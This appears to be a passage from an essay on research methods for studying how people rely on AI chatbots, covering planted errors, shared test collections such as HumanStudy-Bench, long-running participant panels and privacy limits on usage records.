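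Planting errors in real work is also risky. A user might act on a false dose at any moment, so the chatbot would have to reveal the error at once, before the researchers could see whether the user would have caught it. Warning people in advance is fairer but makes them more alert. Deception has practical drawbacks too. Kunar and colleagues found that giving people false feedback about missed cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms, which in a real clinic would mean unnecessary tests for patients.

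Shared tasks would make results easier to compare. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 published experiments with their original materials and statistics so that others could test simulated participants on them. Researchers could build similar collections for testing interfaces on people. But a fixed set of questions becomes easier as models improve, and the answers may end up in training data. Publishing each participant's decisions would help even without shared tasks. Others could recalculate METR's result from its data, while Wang and Hu had only averages from *REL-A.I.* and couldn't work out how much individuals varied.

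Standing panels would follow the same people for months or years, as METR hopes to do with its survey. They could show whether warnings lose their effect and whether people still check answers after a long run of correct ones. But panel members get better with practice, as the raters in the Google DeepMind study seem to have done, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. The AI will also change during the study, so a change in reliance could be a sensible response to a better model. Researchers could separate changes in people from changes in the AI by occasionally giving everyone the same saved answers from an older model. Studying ordinary use would also require records of what people ask chatbots about their health, money and work, and the people most worried about privacy would be the least likely to join.
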